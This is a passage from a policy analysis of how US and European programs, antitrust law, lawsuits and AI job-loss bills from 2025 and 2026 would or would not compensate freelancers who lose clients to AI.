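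The standard of proof matters even more for freelancers. In the earlier example of a writer's market, AI caused only one in four client losses. If a program required AI to be the most likely cause, it would reject everyone, including the writers who had lost work to AI. If it accepted every plausible claim, three quarters of its payments would be for losses that AI did not cause.

Asking the clients would take officials an enormous amount of work. A typical trade petition covered nearly 100 workers with one investigation. A 1,000-worker plant closing would also need only one, but the same total loss spread over 20,000 freelancers might need 28,600, one for each pairing of freelancer and client. Each would concern less than $2,000 on average, so an investigation could easily cost more than the benefit. Dispersal therefore makes compensation harder to administer as well as to win.

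Trade investigators also had trouble determining what had caused job losses. Hyman's method works only because different officials decided similar petitions differently. Leibenluft thinks the program put too much effort into keeping out workers who shouldn't get help and too little into enrolling those who should.

One solution is to presume that automation caused the losses in certain occupations. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed using a list of affected occupations to certify losses to automation. If translators were on the list, they would not have to explain why any particular job disappeared. Leibenluft suggests a similar presumption for workers in high-risk occupations. A program that used such a list would pay some people whose losses had nothing to do with AI and miss others who lost work to AI in unlisted occupations. Workers in every occupation would also have a reason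 to lobby for a place on the list, and freelancers are poorly organized to do that.

### Aid for any loss

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead calls for stronger support for workers who lose a job for any reason. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden, described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Leibenluft also wants most help to be universal, with extra support for workers who face unusual difficulties because of AI.

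This approach is faster and arguably fairer, since an office manager who loses a well-paid job to AI does not obviously deserve more help than a cleaner whose employer goes bankrupt. It also removes the incentive to argue over causes that nobody can establish.

The case for tying aid to the cause of a job loss is mostly political and financial. Fewer people qualify, so the same money can buy each of them more help, and the industry that gains from the change is an obvious source of funds. Legislators might also use a general program as a reason to end a specific one without replacing what it provided. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out trade assistance in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone, but Congress expanded trade assistance instead. The U.S. Department of Labor now wants to serve trade-affected workers through the same system as other displaced workers, while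 their separate funding shrinks.

For freelancers, the choice between these approaches matters less than how each program defines a loss, because "any loss" usually means the loss of a job with an employer.

| Design | What a worker must show | A freelance translator who has lost half her work |
|---|---|---|
| Petition, as for trade | A layoff at a firm, caused by AI | Excluded, because she has no employer |
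| Occupation list | A job loss in a listed occupation | Included only if losing clients counts |
| Longer unemployment insurance | The loss of an insured job | Excluded |
| Payment based on average rates, as for farmers | That she works in an occupation where rates have fallen far enough | Included, if officials can measure the rates |
| Insurance against a fall in income | A large fall in her own income | Included, but officials must check that she did not choose to work less |

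In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) leans toward general aid and does not mention Automation Adjustment Assistance. It ties most of its proposals to the unemployment rate, with one set for about 5 percent, another for about 10 percent and a third for rates above the historical peak. The second set would make extended unemployment insurance automatic and uniform across states. Only the third set explicitly covers underemployed people and those who never qualified for unemployment insurance.

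Freelancers could wait a long time for aid triggered by high unemployment. The unemployment rate was only 4.1 percent in October 2026, and partial losses of work do not raise it. Anthropic says governments should also watch underemployment and wages, but it does not propose levels of either that would trigger aid. Its proposed investment accounts could include workers in exposed occupations much earlier, though the company acknowledges that these accounts would not cushion losses in the near term.

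Insurance against a fall in income would fit freelancers best, since they would need neither an employer nor proof of what caused the loss. It would be hard to run, because freelance income varies a lot in ordinary years and people can turn down work. A program could reduce both problems by covering only large losses, measured against several years of tax returns, but it would then pay more slowly and would not help someone who loses 15 percent of her income.

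## What stops freelancers from organizing, and when have self-employed workers won help?

None of these programs is likely to include freelancers unless somebody demands it. Unions often make such demands for employees. The five staff translators in the earlier example could have formed a union and bargained with the software company over its use of AI. If their freelance colleague had joined other freelancers to demand a minimum rate, the company could have sued them all for price fixing. Self-employed workers have still won help several times, once at a cost to the federal government of more than $130 billion.

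### When bargaining counts as price-fixing

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form a union and requires employers to bargain with it. In 1944 the Supreme Court extended this right to newspaper sellers who were contractors under ordinary legal tests, because in practice they depended on the publishers much as employees do. Congress overruled the Court in 1947 by explicitly excluding independent contractors from the Act. A client can therefore refuse to negotiate with a group of freelancers, or stop hiring them for trying to negotiate.

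Freelancers who organize also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, and freelancers who sell the same service are competitors. If 20 illustrators agree not to draw a magazine cover for less than $500, a court may treat them like companies that fix prices.

Employees once had the same problem. Twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under the Sherman Act were against unions, according to the January 2025 *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity*. Congress responded in 1914 and 1932 with laws that exempt labor disputes from antitrust liability. The 1932 law covers disputes over the terms of employment even if the two sides are not employer and employee, but lawyers disagree about whether this protects contractors.

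The best recent precedent for contractors is a 2022 federal appeals court ruling on jockeys in Puerto Rico. Horse owners had sued 37 jockeys who refused to race, accusing them of organizing an illegal boycott. The court ruled that the labor exemption from antitrust law could protect the jockeys even if they were contractors, because they wanted higher pay and safer conditions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

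An older case is less encouraging. It involved horseshoers, who had more in common with freelancers. They owned their tools, chose their hours, set their own prices and worked for many customers. In 1965 another appeals court refused to protect them after they agreed on a price per horse and boycotted anyone who used non-union horseshoers. The FTC argues that such decisions depended on their facts and did not exclude all contractors. *Parting Shots*, a Federalist Society essay by a critic of the statement, replies that the agency's theory contradicts about a century of case law.

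Under the FTC's reading, the exemption depends mainly on whether a dispute concerns pay for labor or the price of a finished product. A copyeditor who charges by the hour is clearly selling labor. An illustrator who licenses a finished drawing may be selling a product, and a court took roughly that view of playwrights in 1945. The freelancers whom image generators threaten most directly could therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than copyeditors.

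The FTC promised not to sue contractors who bargain over pay for their labor, but its statement does not bind courts or stop clients from suing. The agency issued it six days before President Trump's second inauguration, over the objections of two Republican commissioners. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing and did not address the legal argument. He became FTC chairman the following week.

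The statement was probably still in force in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Federal Trade Commission policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption*, listed it as adopted at that time and showed no later change. Freelancers still could not safely rely on it. In 2017, according to PYMNTS, the same agency had opposed a Seattle law that would have let drivers bargain with Uber and Lyft.

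### What happened in Seattle

In 2015, Seattle passed a law allowing drivers who were independent contractors to choose a representative to bargain over pay with the companies they drove for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued the city.

A state can exempt private groups from antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of letting them fix prices and its officials supervise the result. In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that Washington State had met neither condition. It let the antitrust claims proceed but rejected the Chamber's separate argument that federal labor law barred cities from acting.

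According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Seattle never put the law into effect, removed pay from the subjects for bargaining in 2019, and then decided to regulate drivers' pay directly. The Chamber dropped its case in April 2020, and the city's minimum rates for drivers took effect the next year. The city was able to set rates even though antitrust law had kept the drivers from negotiating them.

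States can still meet the conditions that Seattle did not. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain under state supervision. Neither law covers freelance writers or designers, and extending the right to them would be difficult because their clients are far more scattered. Drivers in most cities work for the same two companies, but most writers and designers would have no large client in common to bargain with, even if antitrust law let them bargain.

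Antitrust law allows freelancers to lobby together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. But the legal barrier to collective bargaining affects their lobbying indirectly. The power to negotiate better pay is a union's main attraction, so an association without it will find it harder to recruit members who would pay for its lobbying.

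### Europe's rules for people who work alone

European Union competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses, but the European Commission has explained in more detail when they may bargain collectively. Its *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) cover people who work alone and sell mainly their own labor.

| A freelancer may bargain together with others if | The Commission's position |
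|---|---|
| One client provides at least half of her work income over one or two years | Competition law does not apply to bargaining with that client |
| She does similar work alongside the client's employees and under its direction | The same |
| She works through a digital labor platform | The same, for bargaining with the platform |
| The client has at least 10 staff, or turnover or assets above €2 million a year | The Commission will not intervene |
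| She is an author or performer using national rules based on EU copyright law | The Commission will not intervene |

A translator who earns a fifth of her income from each of five clients fails the income test. She could still join other translators to bargain with any client that has ten or more staff. One of the Commission's examples concerns film and television translators in a country that has given them bargaining rights. In another, freelance journalists negotiate a 20 percent raise with a publisher.

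The permitted subjects include the conditions under which a client may stop using a freelancer's services. Translators could therefore ask for several months' notice or a final payment before an agency replaces them with software. It is less clear whether they could also limit the agency's use of AI. The guidelines do not cover agreements that restrict a firm's freedom to hire the workers it needs, and an agency might argue that it should be equally free to use software.

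Freelancers may not simply agree on a rate among themselves. In another example, the European Commission's guidelines do not protect delivery riders who agree, without the platforms, that none of them will make more than 20 deliveries in four hours. The Commission also does not require clients to negotiate. In its press release, *Antitrust* (2022), it promises a review by 2030.

These guidelines remove a legal risk, and they make it easier than the FTC's statement does for a freelancer to work out in advance whether she is safe. But somebody still has to find the other translators and persuade them to join, and large clients can wait for them to give up.

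### Why unemployment insurance excludes contractors

States pay for regular unemployment benefits mainly by taxing employers. A firm's tax usually rises when more of its former workers claim benefits, so employers have some reason to avoid layoffs. When someone files a claim, the state can check her past wages and ask the employer why she left.

Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't work for someone without an employer. The state would also struggle to decide when a freelancer was unemployed, because one client may stop hiring her while three others continue. A program for freelancers would need a source of money, a way to verify income and a definition of losing work.

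If the program paid $232 a week for up to 26 weeks, and one insured freelancer in twenty claimed the full amount each year, each claimant would receive about $6,000. That would cost about $300 a year per insured freelancer, or 0.6 percent of a $49,000 income. If the program were voluntary, the people who most expected to lose work would join first, driving up the price for everyone else. A compulsory program would avoid this but would have to make freelancers or their clients pay.

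Andrew Stettner of The Century Foundation told HuffPost in 2021 that Congress could tax the customers of gig platforms, or charge companies that use many contractors a fee for each one. Neither idea would raise much from the small businesses that buy an occasional logo or translation. Equitable Growth also describes a "jobseeker's allowance", a modest weekly benefit for unemployed people who do not qualify for regular unemployment insurance, including the self-employed. A copyeditor who had lost half her clients might not qualify for the allowance either, because she would still have work.

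### Why some freelancers oppose employee status

Treating contractors as employees would give them both bargaining rights and unemployment insurance. Companies that depend on contractors oppose this partly because they would owe payroll taxes and, in many cases, minimum wages and overtime. They also argue that workers would lose control over their time. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, warned that driving would become more like shift work. He had a financial interest in saying so, but about 80 percent of contractors in the official survey said they preferred their arrangement.

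California's AB 5, a law that took effect in January 2020, made it harder for businesses to treat workers as contractors. A publication could buy up to 35 pieces a year from a freelance writer or photographer under easier rules, but above that limit it risked having to hire that person as an employee. Some publishers stopped using freelancers in California. Vox Media, for example, ended its arrangements with about 200 freelancers who covered sports.

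Writers' and photographers' associations sued the state and lobbied the legislature. The lawsuit failed, but in September 2020 the legislature removed the 35-piece limit and exempted many more occupations.

These freelancers lived across a large state and sold work to many different publications, yet they changed a law within nine months of its taking effect. They had lost work suddenly, and they all knew which law was responsible and who could amend it. Publishers wanted the same amendment. It also required no new spending, so the victory is weak evidence that freelancers could win compensation. That November, voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure backed by Uber and similar companies that exempted their drivers from AB 5.

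Some politicians have tried to improve benefits without settling who counts as an employee. Palagashvili reports that by July 2026 ten states had set up voluntary systems of "portable benefits", in which a company can pay into an account that the worker owns and takes from client to client. Paying in is not by itself evidence that the worker is an employee. Freelancers who want to stay independent therefore have no reason to object, but clients do not have to contribute, and one that buys a single translation a year seems unlikely to do so.

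### Pandemic aid for the self-employed

In March 2020 Congress extended unemployment benefits to contractors nationwide for the first time. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13 and signed the CARES Act on March 27. The act created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which paid people who could not work because of the pandemic and did not qualify for regular unemployment insurance, including freelancers and other contractors.

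Congress could move this fast partly because it had an existing program to copy. Disaster Unemployment Assistance already paid self-employed people who lost work because of a hurricane or another declared disaster, and most of its rules applied to the new program too.

The self-employed also had powerful allies. Axios' *Coronavirus rescue bill extends unemployment benefits to gig economy* (2020) reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke with Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, five days before the Senate reached its deal, and wrote to the president two days before the deal. His intervention may not have been decisive. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Announces Historic Expansion Of Unemployment Insurance* (2020) describes wider unemployment insurance as a top Democratic priority, and more than two million Americans had just lost their jobs. But Uber drivers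 had a large company that wanted the government to support them, and few freelance copyeditors do.

Uber also gained from the program, because its drivers received benefits it had not paid into and it did not have to employ them. A letter published by the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2020) objected to this, arguing that workers should receive unemployment aid for which their employer had paid its fair share.

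Although the cause was obvious, officials still had to decide which losses counted. Common Dreams (2020) reported that Democratic senators had complained that the Labor Department's guidance might exclude a driver who was willing to work but had almost no passengers. The department replied that self-employed gig workers could qualify, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *In Letter to Senators, DOL Clarifies Scope of the CARES Act's Pandemic* (2020). A freelancer who loses her clients because of AI is in a similar position to that driver, since she can still work but lacks customers.

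By April 2022 the program had paid out $131.1 billion, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. That is about 166 times Congress's 2017 funding for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Not all of it went to the self-employed, because people with too little work history for regular benefits could also claim. The basic payment averaged $232 a week in the 40 states the auditors analyzed, and until late July 2020 recipients got another $600 a week.

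Freelancers who also earned enough in wages to qualify for regular unemployment insurance generally could not use the new program. A photographer who qualified through a part-time shop job would receive a regular benefit based only on her shop wages, even if most of her income came from photography clients.

### Errors, fraud and the end of the program

For the first nine months of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, applicants only had to certify their own work history and their reason for being out of work. Many had no employer whom state officials could call to check. GAO's 2024 follow-up report, *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, found that fraud was more common in this program than in other unemployment programs. In a sample of payments, one email address was linked to more than 2,000 others.

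The Labor Department later estimated that 35.9 percent of the program's $131 billion in spending, or about $47 billion, was improper, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The department knew that 17.0 percent of the money had been overpaid, and it could not establish whether another 17.4 percent was valid, in some cases because documents were missing. Some of the unverified money must have gone to people who were entitled to it, so the $47 billion is not the amount lost to fraud.

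The much larger sum that news reports often mention covers fraud in every unemployment program during the pandemic. The GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that this fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of benefits. Even if all of the $47 billion had been fraud, more than half of the fraud total would have come from other payments.

Eligible people also had trouble getting money. Applicants waited while states built new systems, one of them on top of a 1970s mainframe. In North Dakota and Wisconsin, Black applicants were about half as likely as white applicants to receive benefits, and the auditors could not explain the gap.

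In December 2020 Congress began requiring documents that proved earlier employment or self-employment. A program designed outside an emergency could start with that rule and check claims against tax returns. It could then avoid the error rate of 2020, though payments would be slower.

Congress extended the program twice and let it expire on September 6, 2021. Twenty states had already left that summer, and the auditors found that demand for benefits in those states stayed fairly high until they left. Many of their governors argued that the payments discouraged people from taking jobs. The Labor Department published its estimate of improper payments in August 2023, too late to have caused the program's end, but the estimate will make a successor harder to defend.

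Legislators had agreed within days on emergency aid paid for by the federal government, but they could not agree on a lasting tax to fund a permanent version. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told HuffPost that he wanted to keep coverage for gig workers but that companies would have to contribute. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, opposed making any pandemic measure permanent. People outside Congress also disagreed about who should pay. The law professor Veena Dubal thought Uber should treat its drivers as employees, while Uber wanted a new kind of social insurance that kept them as contractors.

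### Hollywood's writers and actors

Film and television writers and most actors move from project to project, much as freelancers do. But studios hire them as employees, and both groups have had unions since the 1930s. In 2023 those unions won some of the first contract terms restricting the use of generative AI.

About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work in May. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, joined them in July. Both unions bargained with a single association that represents the major studios. The writers settled in September after 148 days and the actors in November after 118.

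The writers' agreement restricted studios' use of AI without banning it. Studios could not count text from a chatbot as a writer's work, so they could not use it to reduce a screenwriter's credit or pay. They also could not require a writer to use AI, and had to tell her if any material they gave her came from it. Under the actors' agreement, a studio needed an actor's consent to create a digital copy of her and had to pay her for its use. A studio that wanted to use a wholly artificial performer in place of a human had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

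These were private contracts, not laws, so they are better evidence of what workers can win from employers than of how governments respond. The unions did depend on government for the right to bargain. Playwrights' work is much like screenwriters', but playwrights usually keep the copyright in their plays and license them to theaters, and they have no comparable right to bargain.

The unions' power came mainly from stopping most film and television production, though famous actors also drew attention to the strikes. The writers' contract also expired only five months after ChatGPT's release, which gave the studios a deadline to negotiate. If 11,500 freelance copyeditors stopped work on the same day, their clients could turn to other copyeditors or to the software the copyeditors were protesting.

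The unions then went to legislators. In 2024 California passed a law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, that limits contracts allowing a company to replace a performer's work with a digital copy of her. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law also protects performers outside the union, including freelance voice actors. Serlin and You's theory would predict this kind of help from politically active neighbors.

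### Freelancers who went to court

Freelancers without a union can still sue if someone violates a right they hold. Two voice actors in New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through Fiverr, an online labor market, for $1,200 and $400. According to their lawsuit, the buyers said the recordings were for research or internal tests, but the AI company Lovo used them to make and sell imitations of the actors' voices.

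In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and much of their copyright claim, because copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a person's voice. He let the actors proceed with claims under New York laws on contracts, consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice. They had not won, but they could continue suing a much larger opponent without employee status or a strike.

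Book authors won money from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, after three of them sued it for downloading pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI on books could be lawful "fair use", but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, before lawyers' fees and any share for the publisher.

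Copyright law explains why such a scattered group could force a settlement. A court can award at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 480,000 books, damages could range from $360 million to $72 billion. The three authors could also sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers took the case in return for a share of the award. Thousands of writers benefited without paying anything in advance, so Olson's free-rider problem hardly arose.

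But the settlement paid for copying, not for lost work. An author whose pirated book was on the list could collect even if her income had risen, while a copywriter who had lost every client to a chatbot got nothing unless she had written one of the books. The requirement to have registered copyright in time excluded many other authors. Copyeditors own no rights in the manuscripts they correct, and commercial translators often sign theirs away. Illustrators usually have a stronger claim because many keep the copyright in their drawings, but a drawing that imitates an illustrator's style does not infringe her copyright unless it copies something specific.

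### What the successful groups had

| Case | Sudden common shock | Organization behind them | Famous people | Enforceable right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic aid, 2020 | Yes | Other people's, including Uber | No | No | Benefits until September 2021 |
| California writers and photographers, 2020 | Yes, from a new law | Professional associations | No | No | An exemption |
| Hollywood, 2023 | Partly | Strong unions | Yes | Bargaining and strikes | Limits on AI in contracts |
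| Book authors, 2025 | No | Lawyers paid from the award | A few | Copyright | About $3,000 a book |
| Seattle drivers, 2015–2021 | No | A union | No | No | No bargaining over pay, but a city minimum |

Fame seems to matter least, since the self-employed won their largest sum without it. They did not need to live near each other either. The California exemption and pandemic aid both went to people who were scattered across many places and clients but had all been hit at once by something nobody disputed. Governments therefore do not always ignore dispersed workers.

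The authors and the Hollywood unions succeeded without such a sudden shock because they had legal rights that could cost a company a lot of money, and because each faced a single opponent that could settle. Seattle's drivers were organized and had only a few companies to deal with, but they had no secure legal right to bargain over pay, so they had to rely on the city to set it.

Five cases are too few to show how often any of this is enough, and attempts that failed early are easy to overlook. None of the five groups received compensation for work lost to AI. Freelancers who want such compensation might find an ally in a company such as Upwork, which could benefit, as Uber could in 2020, from public benefits that do not turn contractors into employees. For now, a copyeditor loses clients one at a time, and none of them violates her rights by leaving.

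## Whom do the AI job-loss bills of 2025 and 2026 cover?

A freelance copyeditor whose clients leave has no legal claim against them, so any help would have to come from a new law or program. Politicians have proposed or adopted several measures on AI job losses since 2025, but most apply only when an employer lays someone off or a person already qualifies for unemployment insurance. Freelancers usually meet neither condition. The main exception, a bill from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would pay some self-employed people a weekly benefit.

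| Measure | What triggers it | Who reports or pays | Does it count a freelancer's lost clients? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | An AI-related layoff | Major companies report | No | Bill |
| New York's question on layoff notices | A large layoff or closing | Larger employers report | No | In use |
| California's executive order | The governor's instructions | State agencies act | It cannot create a new benefit for her | Signed |
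| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Displacement by AI | AI companies pay | Possibly, for training | Bill |
| NO BOSS Act | A claim for unemployment insurance | State unemployment programs pay | No | Bill |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Unemployment from any cause, with extra help for AI displacement | Employers and the federal government pay | Yes, if she has lost enough work | Draft bill |

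### Measures that count layoffs

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*. A company would have to report replacing 500 employees with software, but not dropping 500 freelance illustrators, because that would not count as a layoff even if the company's email to them mentioned AI. The bill would therefore give companies that want to report fewer layoffs a small reason to cut freelancers first.

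New York's question about automation also covers only employees, because the state's WARN law does. That law applies to businesses with at least 50 full-time employees, a lower threshold than the federal law's. New York has barred state agencies from using AI in ways that would displace workers or affect existing union contracts. A freelancer who translates documents for an agency has no union contract, and the agency might not count sending her fewer documents as displacement.

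California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed an executive order on job displacement by AI. A governor can use such an order to tell state agencies what to study or how to run existing programs, so freelancers could gain from better data or more places in training courses. A new tax or benefit, such as a weekly payment, would need a vote in the legislature.

### Training and new businesses

CBS News reported in October 2026 that many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programs. One of the larger proposals, Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, would tax technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund". The civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports the bill, says it would fund training and paid work that earns people a credential, and would improve the safety net for those who lose "employment" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans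 Act*, 2026). If the safety net depends on having had an employer, most freelancers would get only the training. The bill's other supporters include the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, two unions whose members are mostly employees.

Senators Chris Coons and James Lankford introduced the NO BOSS Act in July 2026. The bill is about self-employment but would not help people who are already freelancers. According to the Office of Senator Lankford's *Lankford, Coons Introduce Bill to Help Unemployed Workers Start Small Businesses*, states may already let some people keep their unemployment benefits while they work full time on starting a business. The bill would loosen the federal limits on who can take part. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) argues that AI will displace workers but also make it easier to start a business.

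Suppose a company replaces both a staff translator and a freelance translator with software. The staff translator could draw benefits while she started freelancing, but the freelance translator would get none and might now have to compete with her for the remaining clients.

### Two ways into Wyden's bill

Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026, with the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senators Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. He called it draft legislation in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), and the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) has a blank where the bill number would go. News reports nevertheless said he had introduced the bill.

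The draft builds on a bill that Wyden introduced in July 2025 and keeps the two sections that matter most to freelancers, on employee status and on a "jobseeker allowance". The terms given here for both come from the 2025 bill, so the final details may differ.

Some freelancers would qualify because the law would start treating them as employees. For unemployment insurance, the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would set almost the same three-part test as California. A freelancer would count as an employee unless she was free from the client's control, did work outside the client's usual business and had an established trade of her own.

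A designer who draws a menu for a restaurant would remain a contractor, because restaurants do not sell design. A copyeditor who works for a book publisher would probably become an employee, even if she chose her own hours and had other clients, because preparing manuscripts is part of a publisher's usual business. The publisher would report her pay to the state and pay unemployment tax on it, so the state would have a record of her earnings if she lost the work. To qualify for unemployment benefits, she would need at least $1,000 in reported pay in her best quarter and $1,500 over about a year.

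Congress would use a tax credit to pressure states to adopt the test. Employers owe a federal tax of 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each employee's annual wages, but the credit normally lowers the rate to 0.6 percent if their state's program meets federal standards. In a state that refused to adopt the test, an employer would owe $420 per employee instead of $42.

The test could lead some clients to drop their freelancers. Publishers stopped using some California freelancers under AB 5, and the legislature then exempted writers, photographers and others. The 2025 bill's section on employee status has no such exemptions, but it applies only to unemployment insurance. A publisher would not also owe the copyeditor a minimum wage or overtime, so it would have less reason to drop her than under AB 5.

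Freelancers who remained contractors could claim the jobseeker allowance. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets it at $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks, with the federal government paying the whole cost. A self-employed person would qualify if she

- was unemployed or partially unemployed;
- had no right to regular unemployment benefits, or a right to less than $250 a week;
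- was able to work, available for work and actively seeking it;
- was at least 19, or had finished high school (18 for people who had been in foster care); and
- had an adjusted gross income below the maximum on which people pay Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026.

She would not have to prove that AI had taken her work, or even how much income she had lost. People looking for their first job could claim the same amount.

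Past income would matter only when unemployment rose above 7.5 percent. People with documented histories of self-employment could then claim a supplement that brought their allowance up to about 75 percent of their average weekly earnings in the last completed tax year. For a designer who had averaged $950 a week, that would be about $713. But unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, so the supplement would not be available now. It would also help less if income fell gradually. If the designer's income had already halved a year before she claimed, the supplement would bring her allowance up to only about $356.

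### What a partial loss would bring

The benefits also depend on how much work a freelancer still has. Suppose a copyeditor and a designer each used to earn $950 a week. The copyeditor earned all of it from publishers that the new test would treat as her employers, while the designer would still count as a contractor.

The U.S. Senate draft sets regular benefits at 75 percent of average weekly earnings in a person's best recent quarter, up to a state maximum, so the copyeditor's full benefit would be about $713. She could claim part of it while working if she earned less than $713 a week. States would have to ignore earnings equal to at least a third of her benefit. The table assumes they would subtract every dollar she earned above that third from her benefit, and that the designer's $250 allowance would follow the same rules.

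| Current weekly earnings | Copyeditor's benefit | Designer's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $713 | $250 |
| $200 | $713 | $133 |
| $475, after losing half | $475 | Nothing |
| $808, after losing 15 percent | Nothing | Nothing |

After losing half her income, the copyeditor would get the lost half back for at least 26 weeks, while the designer would get nothing. Neither would receive anything after a loss of 15 percent, or of about 5 percent, the average that Hui and colleagues reported for writers on Upwork in the first months after ChatGPT's release. So the draft would cover many freelancers in principle but exclude the smaller losses that have probably been most common.

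The rules would also give the copyeditor a reason to turn down work. If she earned $700, she could claim $250 and have $950 in total, but if she earned $808, she would have only $808. A freelancer can keep her earnings down by declining one manuscript, which an employee who works fixed shifts can't easily do.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as looking for work. Many freelancers do this by emailing magazines to ask for assignments, but a state might expect them to apply for jobs, which few contractors want. The Trump administration has proposed a federal rule that would require people seeking benefits to make more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026).

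### Why the self-employed are in the bill

Wyden's draft is good evidence that some leading Democrats have not forgotten freelancers, but AI does not explain why the bill covers them. An earlier version from October 2023 included the same $250 allowance for self-employed workers (Senate Finance Committee, 2023), and the Office of Senator Bennet justified the 2025 version by pointing to the failures of unemployment insurance during the pandemic. Freelancers who lose work to AI would still benefit from the bill.

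The draft has one program specifically for AI, called Transition Wages. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. She also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. If only people who have lost a job qualify, the program may leave out freelancers who have lost only some of their clients.

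Wyden wants to raise money for worker assistance through a separate bill that would put an excise tax on companies that operate data centers and end some of their tax breaks. A few large companies would bear most of that cost, which gives them a strong reason to oppose the bill. The National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America have endorsed the benefits bill. None of them is a freelancers' association, so freelancers would again depend largely on lobbying by other groups.

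The bill's prospects are poor for now. congress.wiki lists no progress on the 2025 version after Wyden introduced it, and Blake thinks the new one is unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. This Congress ends in January 2027, and Wyden would have to start again if the bill hasn't passed by then. Even if the draft became law, states would have until January 2028 to adopt most of its changes to regular benefits.

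### What state legislators have proposed

Wyden's draft is unlike most of what state legislators have proposed. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes three years of data on state AI bills, which he assembled with the help of AI coding agents. Many of the bills concern child safety and schools. Most of the labor bills limit employers' use of AI to monitor workers or make automated decisions, such as whom to hire or fire. Hall found no state or federal bill that took drastic action against mass displacement.

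He also found that Democrats' bills mostly deal with monitoring and automated decisions, while Republicans' bills tend to deal with collecting data, reporting effects on jobs and planning for the workforce. The federal bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the Warner-Hawley bill, the NO BOSS Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would collect information or help people start businesses, but only Democrats sponsor the new income support in Wyden's draft.

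Hall's essay dates from May 2026, before Kelly and Wyden released their bills, and it describes broad patterns without giving counts. His findings still fit the other evidence about freelancers. Rules on automated decisions could help a contractor if a website's software closed their account, but not if their clients stopped posting jobs.

Some state measures could help freelancers without mentioning them. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence workers' and employers' choices, "buffers" such as unemployment benefits, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates. Its two state examples are a right to retraining and rules that keep a human involved in automated work.

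A right to retraining probably means little to someone without an employer, but a rule that requires human work creates demand that freelancers can meet as well as employees. In 2024, for example, the federal health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical text, and a hospital could hire a freelancer to do that. The freelancer might earn less for checking a translation than for writing one, but would keep some of the work.

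### Britain and the European Union

Self-employed people in Britain whose income falls can already claim Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for low-income households, but it depends on their household's income and savings. After a startup period, officials usually assume that a self-employed person earns at least a minimum amount, even in months when she earns less. A freelancer who has lost most of her clients may therefore get less than she would if the payment were based on her actual earnings.

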